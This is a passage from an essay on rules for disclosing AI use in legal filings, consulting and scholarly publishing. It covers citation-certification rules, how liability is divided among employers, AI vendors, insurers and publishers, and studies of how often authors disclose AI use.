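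Making disclosure voluntary doesn't protect the people who still choose to disclose. It only permits silence, which has its own risk. Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing and, as an illustrative figure, 40% by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above one half. That chance is probably far lower for a designer who checks the work well, so the penalty falls mostly on honest people, as the critics say.

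In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), at Duke University, found something similar among colleagues. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, people rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got help elsewhere. In a simulated hiring decision, the penalty came mainly from people who seldom used AI themselves. If that holds outside the laboratory, the penalty should shrink as more managers use AI, although Schilke and Reimann think it is unclear whether it will fade.

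Results for scientific writing are milder. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, in which readers rated research abstracts whose disclosures described different amounts of human and AI work. Abstracts written by a person and edited by a model were rated highest for clarity, while those written entirely by a model were rated lowest for quality and trust. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from, and a statement settled their suspicions and raised their trust. Disclosure may therefore help someone who used AI only to improve their English.

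None of these experiments shows how a judge would treat a brief, or an editor a paper, that disclosed AI use. The nearest evidence from professionals is *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with editors of health professions education journals. The editors had a non-punitive attitude to disclosure, and the study advises authors, "When in doubt, disclose". But people often describe themselves as fairer than they are, and the study calls on journals to track how disclosures influence their decisions.

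It is also uncertain whether the penalty shrinks when the signer describes how they verified the work. Schilke and Reimann's finding that rewording doesn't help suggests that a reassuring phrase won't be enough, but Akpinar and colleagues' readers cared how much of the work a person had done. A phrase such as "reviewed by a human" is easy to add even when it is untrue, so readers are right to discount it. A statement that a named colleague opened all 60 sources on a given date is more credible because anyone could catch the lie. An experiment comparing the two would be cheap to run and would help settle whether disclosure rules should cover verification.

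### Certifying accuracy instead

A court concerned about false citations can ask signers to vouch for the citations without asking about AI, as the Supreme Court of Florida did when it amended Rule 2.515. The amendment added a representation that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Signers already had to represent that they have read the filing, that to the best of their knowledge, information and belief there are good grounds to support it, and that they are not filing it to cause delay.

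The words "to the best of the signer's knowledge" apply only to the promise about good grounds, so on the plain text, a lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has still broken the promise about authorities. The lawyer's honesty can affect only the penalty, which a judge may impose after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard.

But the signer promises only a result, not a way of reaching it. A lawyer who checks none of the citations still keeps the promise if the AI tool happens to get them right. The bankruptcy court in San Diego goes further and has filers certify that they checked the AI's work by means other than AI. It is unclear whether "accurately cited" covers misdescribed sources. If it means only that the case name, volume and page are right, a real case cited for something it never held would fall under the promise about good grounds, where the signer's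 honest belief would be a defence.

Black, a lawyer in New York, thinks even Florida's rule goes too far. She argues that it should go without saying that lawyers cite real cases, and that the problem is incompetence, which courts can already punish. Roberts also calls AI certifications redundant. They may be right that certifying adds no new duty, but it takes an honest lawyer almost no effort, and its effect on behaviour depends on whether people read what they sign.

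### Filing a copy of every case

Walter proposes a requirement that is harder to meet without thinking than signing a statement. Lawyers would have to file an "authentication folder" containing a copy of every case they cite. The court's electronic filing system would compare the brief's list of authorities with the folder and reject the filing if any copy was missing. The lawyer would then find out about an invented case before the judge or the other side saw the brief. Walter thinks the burden is modest, since lawyers must check their citations anyway and can download each case as they read it.

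He assumes that nobody can produce a copy of a case that doesn't exist, but when the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* ordered the lawyers to file the decisions they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. A system that checked only whether each citation had a matching document would have accepted that text. To catch it, the court would have to compare the copies with an official database, and if its software can do that, it can check the citations directly, without the folder.

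The folder would still help people find misdescribed sources, since a judge or opponent who doubts a citation could open the case at once. It would be more useful if lawyers had to mark the passage they relied on, because they would have to find it first.

Roberts has a lighter proposal, a "Hyperlink Rule" under which every citation must link to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would find nothing to link to. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of AI-related court filings, supports the idea. Tyler Maulsby, who represented one of the *Mata* lawyers, objects in Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* that AI can invent links as well as cases, that many legal AI tools already supply links which lawyers don't open, and that the work would burden small firms most. Daniel Ho of Stanford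 University adds that many links would lead to expensive databases that other people can't open. Roberts would exempt people without lawyers unless a judge orders otherwise, which spares them the extra work but leaves a gap, since they too file invented cases. No court had formally adopted his rule when Law360 reported on it.

The idea applies well to consulting. The health authority could have required a copy of the source behind each of the five headline figures, with the relevant passage marked. That would have made the supervisor's fifteen-minute check a condition of the contract, and the analyst would have had to find the passages before the firm delivered the report.

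### What voluntary disclosure gives up

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can cite Akpinar and colleagues, whose readers speculated when a text carried no statement. If disclosure is voluntary, silence may mean that the author used no AI, or used it and preferred not to say. Hosseini and colleagues would answer that readers already have to guess, because so many authors ignore the rules. An unenforced mandate may even be worse than voluntary disclosure, if readers take silence to mean that the author used no AI.

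Disclosure can also prompt readers to check sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) reports an experiment on news articles in which some readers saw a one-line statement of AI use and others a detailed one. Only the detailed statement reduced trust, but readers checked the article's sources more often with either, and most often with the detailed one. Crampton wanted opposing lawyers to respond in this way, and the result weakens the claim that a bare statement is useless. However, news readers choose what to read for interest, and a reviewer with a deadline may behave differently.

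Investigators also lose evidence when AI use goes undisclosed. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* argues for disclosure when AI systems carry out large parts of a study on their own. If someone later questions the results, a record of what the AI did helps to establish where the fault lies, and can protect a scientist who acted properly. Resnik and Hosseini's mandatory tier would already cover nearly all such work, so this argument is mainly an objection to having no disclosure duty at all.

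The remaining dispute is whether the disclosure penalty is unfair. A reader may reasonably take AI use as a sign that the author put in less effort. Suppose that 90% of people who write a literature review unaided have read the sources they cite, but only 50% of those who draft with AI have, and that half of all authors use AI. A reader who doesn't know whether an author used AI should be 70% confident that the author read the sources. If the author discloses AI use, that confidence should fall to 50%. These numbers are invented, but if the true rates differ in the same direction, it is reasonable for readers to trust the average author who discloses AI use somewhat less.

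Judging authors by the average AI user is unfair to one who read everything. Saying only "I used AI" doesn't set that author apart, but showing the reader the marked passages could. The reasoning also doesn't apply to language editing. A chemist who asks a chatbot to correct their English has given no sign of carelessness in the laboratory, and reviewers who mark the paper down for it are penalising the chemist for their first language.

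## The view that employers, AI companies and publishers should share the blame

Most of the rules described so far hold signers responsible for errors whether or not they disclose their use of AI. Critics who want to spread the blame point out that an employer sets the deadline, an AI company sells a tool that invents references, and a publisher may charge thousands of dollars for an article that contains them. Each could prevent some errors, but often loses less than the signer when one gets through.

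### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When a system fails, the public and the courts blame the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense.

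Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. On the night of the accident a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant's organisation, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

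Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention stopped with them, even though designers had built a control room that hid the facts and managers had told workers to test valves in ways that saved money.

Her article opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

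### When staff must use AI and catch its errors

In the invented case, the analyst's position resembles that of the plant's operators, because the firm chose the tool and set the deadline. But the comparison is weak for a single fake reference, because the analyst could have searched for the trial by its title, while the operators couldn't see the water level.

The case for sharing the blame becomes stronger over a year's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst signs 20 chapters a year with 60 references each, that 1% of the references are bad, and that the analyst checks them all but misses one bad reference in 20. The analyst then faces 12 bad references a year and has about a 70% chance of letting at least one through within two years. Software can lower the miss rate for fabricated references, though much less for misdescribed sources. Still, even careful people can't catch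 every error, so a firm that expects them to and punishes whoever lets one through will often be punishing bad luck.

The shorter deadline makes this worse, because AI turns checking into a separate task. An analyst who finds a trial in a database and reads the abstract already knows that the trial exists. If an AI tool supplies the reference, someone has to set aside time to check it. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) reports this change, based on interviews with people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses. Workers put less effort into writing and more into verifying the text, tracing where its claims came from and deciding what they would not delegate. They found AI drafts valuable mainly once the drafts were safe to send to a client, and some workers abandoned drafts that took too much work to repair. A firm that counts only the hours saved on drafting will leave the three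 hours of checking out of its schedule.

It is plausible that short deadlines let more fabricated references into print, but there is little direct evidence. In a 2025 survey by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and some said they lacked the time to examine it. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure the errors people missed. A better test would give professionals the same AI-written chapter under a normal deadline and a halved one, and count the errors they let through, but such experiments seem to be rare.

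### The cheapest person to prevent the error

The main argument for leaving the loss with the user comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, since that gives them a reason to take precautions. With AI-assisted work, this seems to be the user, who chose the tool, saw a warning that it makes mistakes, and knew which claims mattered. For example, the analyst could have caught the fake in under a minute.

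All of this holds for a freelance researcher who pays for their own chatbot, but less of it holds for an employee. The analyst didn't choose the tool, and the warning may sit in a contract they have never seen or in a line under the chat box that looks the same every day. Prevention is also easier at a larger scale. An analyst can run a checker on one chapter, a firm can run it on every report it issues, and an AI company can build it into the tool for all its customers. The link-testing program that Rao and colleagues tried shows that this can work. The AI company may therefore be best placed to prevent fabricated references, but a person who can open and understand the source is still best placed to prevent misdescriptions of it.

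Splitting the blame can also weaken the incentive to check for errors. Suppose a check costs $50 and prevents an expected loss of $100. Someone who bears the whole loss will pay for the check. If four parties each bear a quarter of the loss, the check saves each of them only $25, and none of them will pay for it alone. A sensible version of the shared view therefore ties each party's share to something that party failed to do. The analyst answers for not running the checker, the firm for a schedule with no time to check, and the AI company for selling a tool that writes references without looking them up.

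### Employers

In most legal systems, an employer must compensate outsiders for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. This rule, called vicarious liability, applies even if the managers did nothing wrong. The health authority would probably also have a claim for breach of contract, since consultants normally promise to take reasonable care. For that claim, it would hardly matter whether the analyst or the tool had made up the trial. However, many contracts cap what the firm owes, and some consultancies whose work was found to contain AI errors have refunded only part of their fee.

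A firm that compensates a client can still blame the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver whose carelessness had injured a colleague. The employer's insurers had brought the claim in its name, and insurers later agreed not to use this right in ordinary cases. A modern firm is much more likely to dismiss the analyst than to sue.

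Employers also have a duty to supervise, which American legal ethics rules spell out. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on how their firm may use it, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that staff meet their professional duties when using it. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory. It treats checking as part of the job, which clients can be charged for. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a tool to draft a pleading may bill for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft.

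Under Rule 11 in American federal courts, a law firm shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaks the rule, unless the circumstances are exceptional. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge made the firm jointly liable with two of its lawyers for a $5,000 penalty.

Neither example binds a consultancy, but a court could use similar reasoning. The authority could argue that the firm itself was negligent, not just liable for an analyst's carelessness, if it showed that the firm had halved the drafting time and assigned nobody to check the references. This claim fits what went wrong better than a claim against the analyst alone.

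*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability for firms that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A firm would be liable whether or not anyone was careless, so it could not use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. The people who set the agent's operating limits would be responsible. At the consulting firm these would probably be managers, but a junior analyst who writes the instructions might count too, which would bring back the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

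### AI companies' terms of service

AI companies' contracts leave almost all the risk of inaccuracy with the customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers accept that factual claims in its models' output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy", and they must pass this warning on to their own users. Anthropic doesn't warrant that the output is accurate. It excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

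OpenAI's terms are similar. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, individuals use its output at their "sole risk". OpenAI's liability is capped at $100 or what the person paid for the service over 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover no more than $240. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of output and capped liability at what the customer paid over 12 months, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A newer version took effect in January 2026. In July, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, still listed a clause disclaiming OpenAI's liability for customer content.

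Both companies accept far more liability for intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone's rights, and will pay the judgment without applying the cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a comparable promise to customers who connect their own software to its models, unless the customer knew or should have known of the infringement. Neither promise covers a client's losses from a false reference.

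This difference has a reasonable explanation. Customers can't inspect the training data for copyright problems, but they can look up a reference. An AI company also doesn't know whether a paragraph will end up in a birthday speech or a hospital's budget, so it can't price the risk of an error. But the explanation is weaker for fabricated references, because their number depends heavily on how the company builds its product.

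The health authority never agreed to these terms, so the caps don't bind it. It would still have to persuade a court that the AI company owed it a duty of care, and courts seldom let outsiders recover purely financial losses. In May 2026 Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported that clients who sued law firms for negligence were not also suing the makers of legal AI tools. According to the article, Testudo, which arranges insurance for AI liability, explains this by saying that the law firm takes on the liability when it reviews the output before it reaches anyone else. On that reasoning, the firm's review protects the vendor as well as the client, even when the reviewer had no real chance of catching the error.

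### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European law overrides such terms for some kinds of harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the final text, published by the Council of the European Union, software counts as a product even when people use it online, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

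The directive doesn't cover a professional's purely financial loss. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for property used only for work, data used even partly for work, or "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any injury or damage. A lawyer fined over an invented case or an analyst who loses a job therefore gets nothing under it. Neither does the health authority, both because it isn't an individual and because its loss is financial. All three can still sue under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in some of those cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

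A patient might have a stronger claim. Suppose the authority closed a home-visit service to pay for the clinics, and a patient who had relied on the visits was seriously harmed. That harm would be a personal injury, but the claim would face two obstacles. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, and a court might decide that a false reference in a report is only information. It also defines a defect as a lack of safety, not unfitness for use. A drafting tool that invents trials is plainly unfit for writing evidence chapters, but it is harder to say whether it is unsafe, especially when four people could have checked its work before the authority relied on it.

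### Insurers

Consultants, lawyers and architects usually buy professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, which pays when a client sues over bad work. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI from this cover.

The AI exclusions that many American insurers are filing matter least here. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording, published three optional exclusions for generative AI dated January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists the excluded harms as bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. These exclusions attach to general liability policies, which seldom cover bad professional advice anyway.

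Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, introduced in 2025, is a greater threat to the consulting firm because the insurer wrote it for errors and omissions policies, among others. It removes cover for content created with AI and for failing to notice that a third party used AI. A firm that banned AI could therefore lose its cover because a freelancer had used ChatGPT. Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which would cover many spam filters. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) calls this definition extraordinarily broad.

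Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes another policy that excludes claims and defence costs "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. Read literally, this exclusion could leave a firm without cover for its defence costs even when a client wrongly accuses it of using AI.

It isn't clear how many firms have such clauses. Brokers told Insurance Insider US that they had seen sweeping exclusions on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but that most professional policies still didn't mention AI, which usually leaves the policyholder a good argument for cover. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents, points out that insurers often file a form with regulators just to have it available. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*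 (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally's company sells insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, so it gains if firms worry about the gap in cover.

Small firms are the most exposed. Haynes Boone advises policyholders to negotiate the wording of their policies, but a five-person consultancy has little to bargain with. Its clients are exposed too, because they may win a judgment that the consultancy can't pay.

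Insurers could also encourage checking. Analysts quoted by Big "I" expect some AI exclusions to rule out all coverage and others to still cover AI use that is disclosed and auditable. With the second kind, a firm would need records of its AI use to stay insured. Insurers would have a financial reason to read those disclosures, and the duty to provide them would fall on the firm that sets the deadlines.

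### Publishers

Some open-access journals charge authors more than $10,000 to publish an article. Critics think a publisher that charges this much should at least make sure the references exist. Most large publishers already match references against databases to create the links in their online articles, so they find out about unmatched ones before publication. For the wildlife disease article, a simple check of dates would have been enough.

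Publishers answer that authors have accepted responsibility for their references, and that reviewers are unpaid and should spend their time on the science. They add that many references that databases fail to match are real, because databases have poor coverage of book chapters, government reports and work in some languages. A strict filter would therefore cause far more problems for historians than for chemists.

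False alarms are a real problem, but checking them would probably take little time. By CIDRAP's figure, one biomedical paper in 277 has a fabricated reference. If each paper has 40 references, 277 papers have about 11,000. If software wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones, an editor would have to look up about 220 real references to find the paper with the fake. At 40 seconds each, that takes about two and a half hours, or roughly half a minute per paper published. The publisher could also ask authors for a link to or a copy of each flagged reference.

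Publishers have a better case for avoiding blame when a paper misdescribes a source, because software can't reliably catch that error. It would therefore be fair to hold publishers responsible for references that don't exist, and authors responsible for what they say their sources show.

### Dividing the health authority's loss

Suppose the health authority spent $1 million on clinics that did no good, and would not have paid for them without the 12% figure. The authority also paid the firm $100,000 for the report. The analyst has $30,000 in savings. The firm pays $20,000 a year for the AI tool, and its professional insurance covers everything above the first $50,000. The contract doesn't cap the firm's liability. The table shows how each route divides the $1 million. The firm published the report itself, so any loss assigned to the publisher falls on the firm.

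| Route | Analyst | Firm | Insurer | AI company | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the analyst is liable | $30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $970,000 |
| Firm liable, insurance covers AI | 0 | $50,000 | $950,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm liable, insurance excludes AI | 0 | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the firm has only $300,000 | 0 | $300,000 | 0 | 0 | $700,000 |
| Uninsured firm recovers the most it can from the AI company | 0 | $980,000 | 0 | $20,000 | 0 |
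| EU Product Liability Directive alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Firm, as publisher, only refunds its fee | 0 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 | $900,000 |
| Hypothetical law that makes the AI company pay a quarter | 0 | $750,000 | 0 | $250,000 | 0 |

If only the analyst is liable, the authority bears nearly the whole loss, because a junior employee can't pay it. That is a good reason to hold the firm liable, even if the analyst was entirely at fault. The firm can recover at most 2% of the loss from the AI company, and perhaps nothing, since the terms exclude indirect losses.

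Under the hypothetical law, the AI company would pass the cost on to its customers. If one customer in 10,000 caused a loss like this each year, the price would rise by about $25 per customer. This would be unfair to careful firms, which would pay the same increase as careless ones, but the company would gain by making its tool check references before showing them.

The table counts only money. The analyst pays nothing in seven of the eight rows, but could lose their job in any of them.

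## Do disclosure rules change what people do?

If the firm had required a statement of AI use, the analyst might have written the evidence chapter without the tool, or used it as before and admitted it. Or having to write the statement might have prompted them to look up the 60 references and find the invented trial. The health authority would care mostly about errors, but researchers have mostly measured AI use and honesty about it, which are easier to count.

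### Use of AI with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025) ran the largest study of AI use, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. In January 2025 they collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. Disclosure of AI use was required by 3,556 journals, 1,529 did not mention AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of the 5.2 million papers these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

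He and Bu's method estimates AI use in a group of papers, but not in any individual paper. Language models use some adjectives more often than people do, so the method finds the mixture of typical human and typical AI writing that best matches the adjectives in, for example, all the abstracts published in one month by journals with a policy. If a mixture of 15% AI and 85% human text fits best, the estimate is 15%. Three other methods, including a commercial AI-text detector, showed similar trends.

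The estimates rose steeply from 2023, at the same pace in journals with and without a policy. This is weaker evidence about disclosure rules than the paper's title suggests. Among the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so an increase in use does not show that the rules failed.

The comparison is also imprecise, as He and Bu acknowledge. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of them had not mentioned AI in January. Authors also tend to draft a paper before they know which journal will accept it, so one journal's policy can affect only some of the writing.

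### A ban on AI in peer review

A ban is a fairer test of whether a rule can reduce use. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) prohibited reviewers for its journals from using generative AI in late 2023. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale, who both work for the AACR, ran 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024 through an AI detector. The number of flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban, and then started rising again.

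They call this a drop of more than 50% in their abstract, but a fall from 46 to 34 is a drop of 26%. They may have meant the share of comments flagged, but that share could have halved only if the number of reviews had grown by almost half in one quarter.

Even 26% may overstate the effect, because counts this small vary by chance. Two quarters with the same underlying rate would differ by 12 or more about one time in five. But detections had been climbing throughout 2023, so without the ban the next count would probably have been above 46. The ban may have deterred reviewers for a few months, but in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, an average of 87 a quarter, nearly twice the figure before the ban.

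Asking reviewers to disclose AI use works no better. The JAMA Network asks reviewers whether they used AI but also tells them not to put manuscripts into AI tools. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that even at the journal with the highest rate, 0.9% of reviewers declared any use. A reviewer who says yes may be admitting to breaking the rule, so the answers are weak evidence of how many reviewers use AI.

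### How many authors disclose

Most journals allow authors to use AI, so authors have less to hide, but few declare it. Perlis and colleagues counted 2,257 declarations among 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025, or 2.7%. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that period. In a later count of more than 105,000 manuscripts, reported in *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (MedPage Today, 2026), the rate was 5.97% in the final month, October 2025.

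BMJ Group, which publishes *The BMJ*, made its question about AI use mandatory in April 2024. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals disclosed AI use. The rate was 4.5% in April and 7.3% in October.

Europe's disclosure rate in this study must have been about 7%, although it has been reported as 31%. A conference abstract, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, gives 31% for Europe, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) repeats it as Europe's disclosure rate. But 31% of the 6,523 European manuscripts would be about 2,000, and only 1,431 manuscripts worldwide included a disclosure. The 31% must be Europe's share of those disclosures, or about 440 manuscripts.

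Both research teams think authors under-report. In the surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite, between 28% and 76% of researchers had used AI. Comparing those figures with disclosure rates exaggerates the gap, because a survey counts anyone who has ever used AI for research, while a submission form asks about one manuscript. If 60% of researchers use AI, but each on only a quarter of their papers, it would be used in 15% of manuscripts, which is still more than twice the disclosure rate BMJ Group found.

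A better comparison uses the same manuscripts for both figures. Nair, writing for Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers, reports that a detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts submitted to AACR's journals in half a year, while 9% of authors disclosed AI use. The figures fit the first half of 2025. Nair's date, the first half of 2024, cannot be right, because Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts in the whole of 2024. On Nair's date, about 2,580 of those would have arrived by June, leaving only about 170 flagged among the other 4,800, while AI use was climbing.

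Out of every 100 manuscripts, then, the detector flagged 36, and nine included a disclosure of AI use. Even if all nine were among the 36, only one flagged manuscript in four would have come with a disclosure. The true share is probably lower, because some authors disclose uses that the detector doesn't pick up. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector flagged only six of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles whose authors had disclosed AI help with writing. If the same proportion held for the cancer journals, about one flagged manuscript in ten would have come with a disclosure.

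Published articles disclose AI use even less often. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers in that quarter showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. They suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to declare their use, although, as Mirończuk points out, they do not show that policies caused the rise. However, two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, compared with about 70% of all papers if journals with and without policies publish similar numbers. Researchers therefore seem to have disclosed at much the same low rate whether or not the journal had a policy.

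Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section, whereas EMNLP let them answer in a checklist or in the main text. These figures don't measure compliance, because nobody knows how many of the authors used AI. In the autumn of 2025, when authors submitted the ICLR papers, about 6% of JAMA Network manuscripts carried a declaration, and that gap is too large to come only from computer scientists using AI more. An author who adds a statement doesn't stand out in a field where most papers have one.

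A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee candour. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions from different authors. It said that AI had only refined the language and that the authors took full responsibility, and a detector classified the statement as AI-written. Some of those authors may have used AI as the statement describes, but identical wording in 95 unrelated papers doesn't help reviewers decide what to check.

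### Why the rates differ

| Study | Where the researchers looked | Period | Papers disclosing AI use | Papers with signs of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlis and colleagues | Submission forms, 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Not measured |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submission forms, 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| AACR, reported by Nair | Submission process and abstracts | First half of 2025 | 9% | 36% |
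| Wolfrath and colleagues | Published articles, *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% | 2.7%, rising to 11.3% |
| He and Bu | Published full texts, leading journals | From 2023 | 0.1% | About 40 times the disclosure rate in early 2025 |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR 2026 submissions | 2025 | 64% | Not measured |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Accepted EMNLP 2025 papers | 2025 | 40% | Not measured |

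Much of the difference in disclosure rates comes from where the researchers looked. At *JAMA Network Open*, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions, but Wolfrath and colleagues found disclosures in only 15 of 7,251 published articles. Their search covered only writing help from named chatbots, and it began in 2022, well before the journal asked about AI use. If all 15 articles appeared after the rule began, in roughly the last half of the period, the rate for that half would still be only about 0.4%. Part of the remaining gap may come from rejected papers. According to the MedPage Today report, manuscripts that the JAMA Network's editors rejected before review, or that authors withdrew, were more likely to declare AI use than those the editors accepted or sent back for revision. Some declarations on the form may also never have reached the published article.

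He and Bu may have missed some statements too. They report disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but many journals want them in a separate section just before the references. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) examined 2,046 articles published in 24 journals between January and July 2025 and found statements in 51, or 2.5%. That is about six times the rate He and Bu found for early 2025, though the two studies also cover different fields.

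False alarms make authors look less honest than they are, because people who wrote their own work have nothing to disclose. Evanko and Di Natale's detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms explain almost none of the 36%. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector was less reliable, flagging up to 2.2% of articles in some months before such tools were popular. If its false-alarm rate were 1%, about 70 of the 195 articles it flagged would be human work. Detectors also miss some AI text, which makes authors look more honest than they are, because those who secretly used AI and went undetected aren't counted.

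Neither detector can distinguish a paragraph that a chatbot invented from one that it translated or polished, which matters because authors disagree about whether polishing needs disclosing. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, which Mirończuk cites, more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. People may see little need to report something so widely accepted. One professor told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that declaring language help would never cross their mind, and a survey of 777 researchers, which Mohapatra and Pruthi describe, found that people may stay silent because they consider their use of AI appropriate or normal.

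Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, has less patience with such explanations than He and Bu, who described authors' silence as a cautious approach. Glynn told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That seems right for an author who has a chatbot draft the discussion section and then ticks "no" on a mandatory form, but it is harsh on one whose chatbot fixed a few sentences, since some journals exempt such help and others do not. Glynn proposes ending exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary. That would make the rules easier to follow and enforce, but it would also produce many more statements like the 95 identical ones.

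Fear of the disclosure penalty probably also keeps some authors from disclosing AI use. The cancer journals were more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if an AI detector had flagged its text. The Scholarly Kitchen took this as bias against disclosed AI use, but at least three-quarters of the authors whose text the detector flagged in the later AACR sample had disclosed nothing. The editors may have thought the papers were weak.

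### Canada's Federal Court

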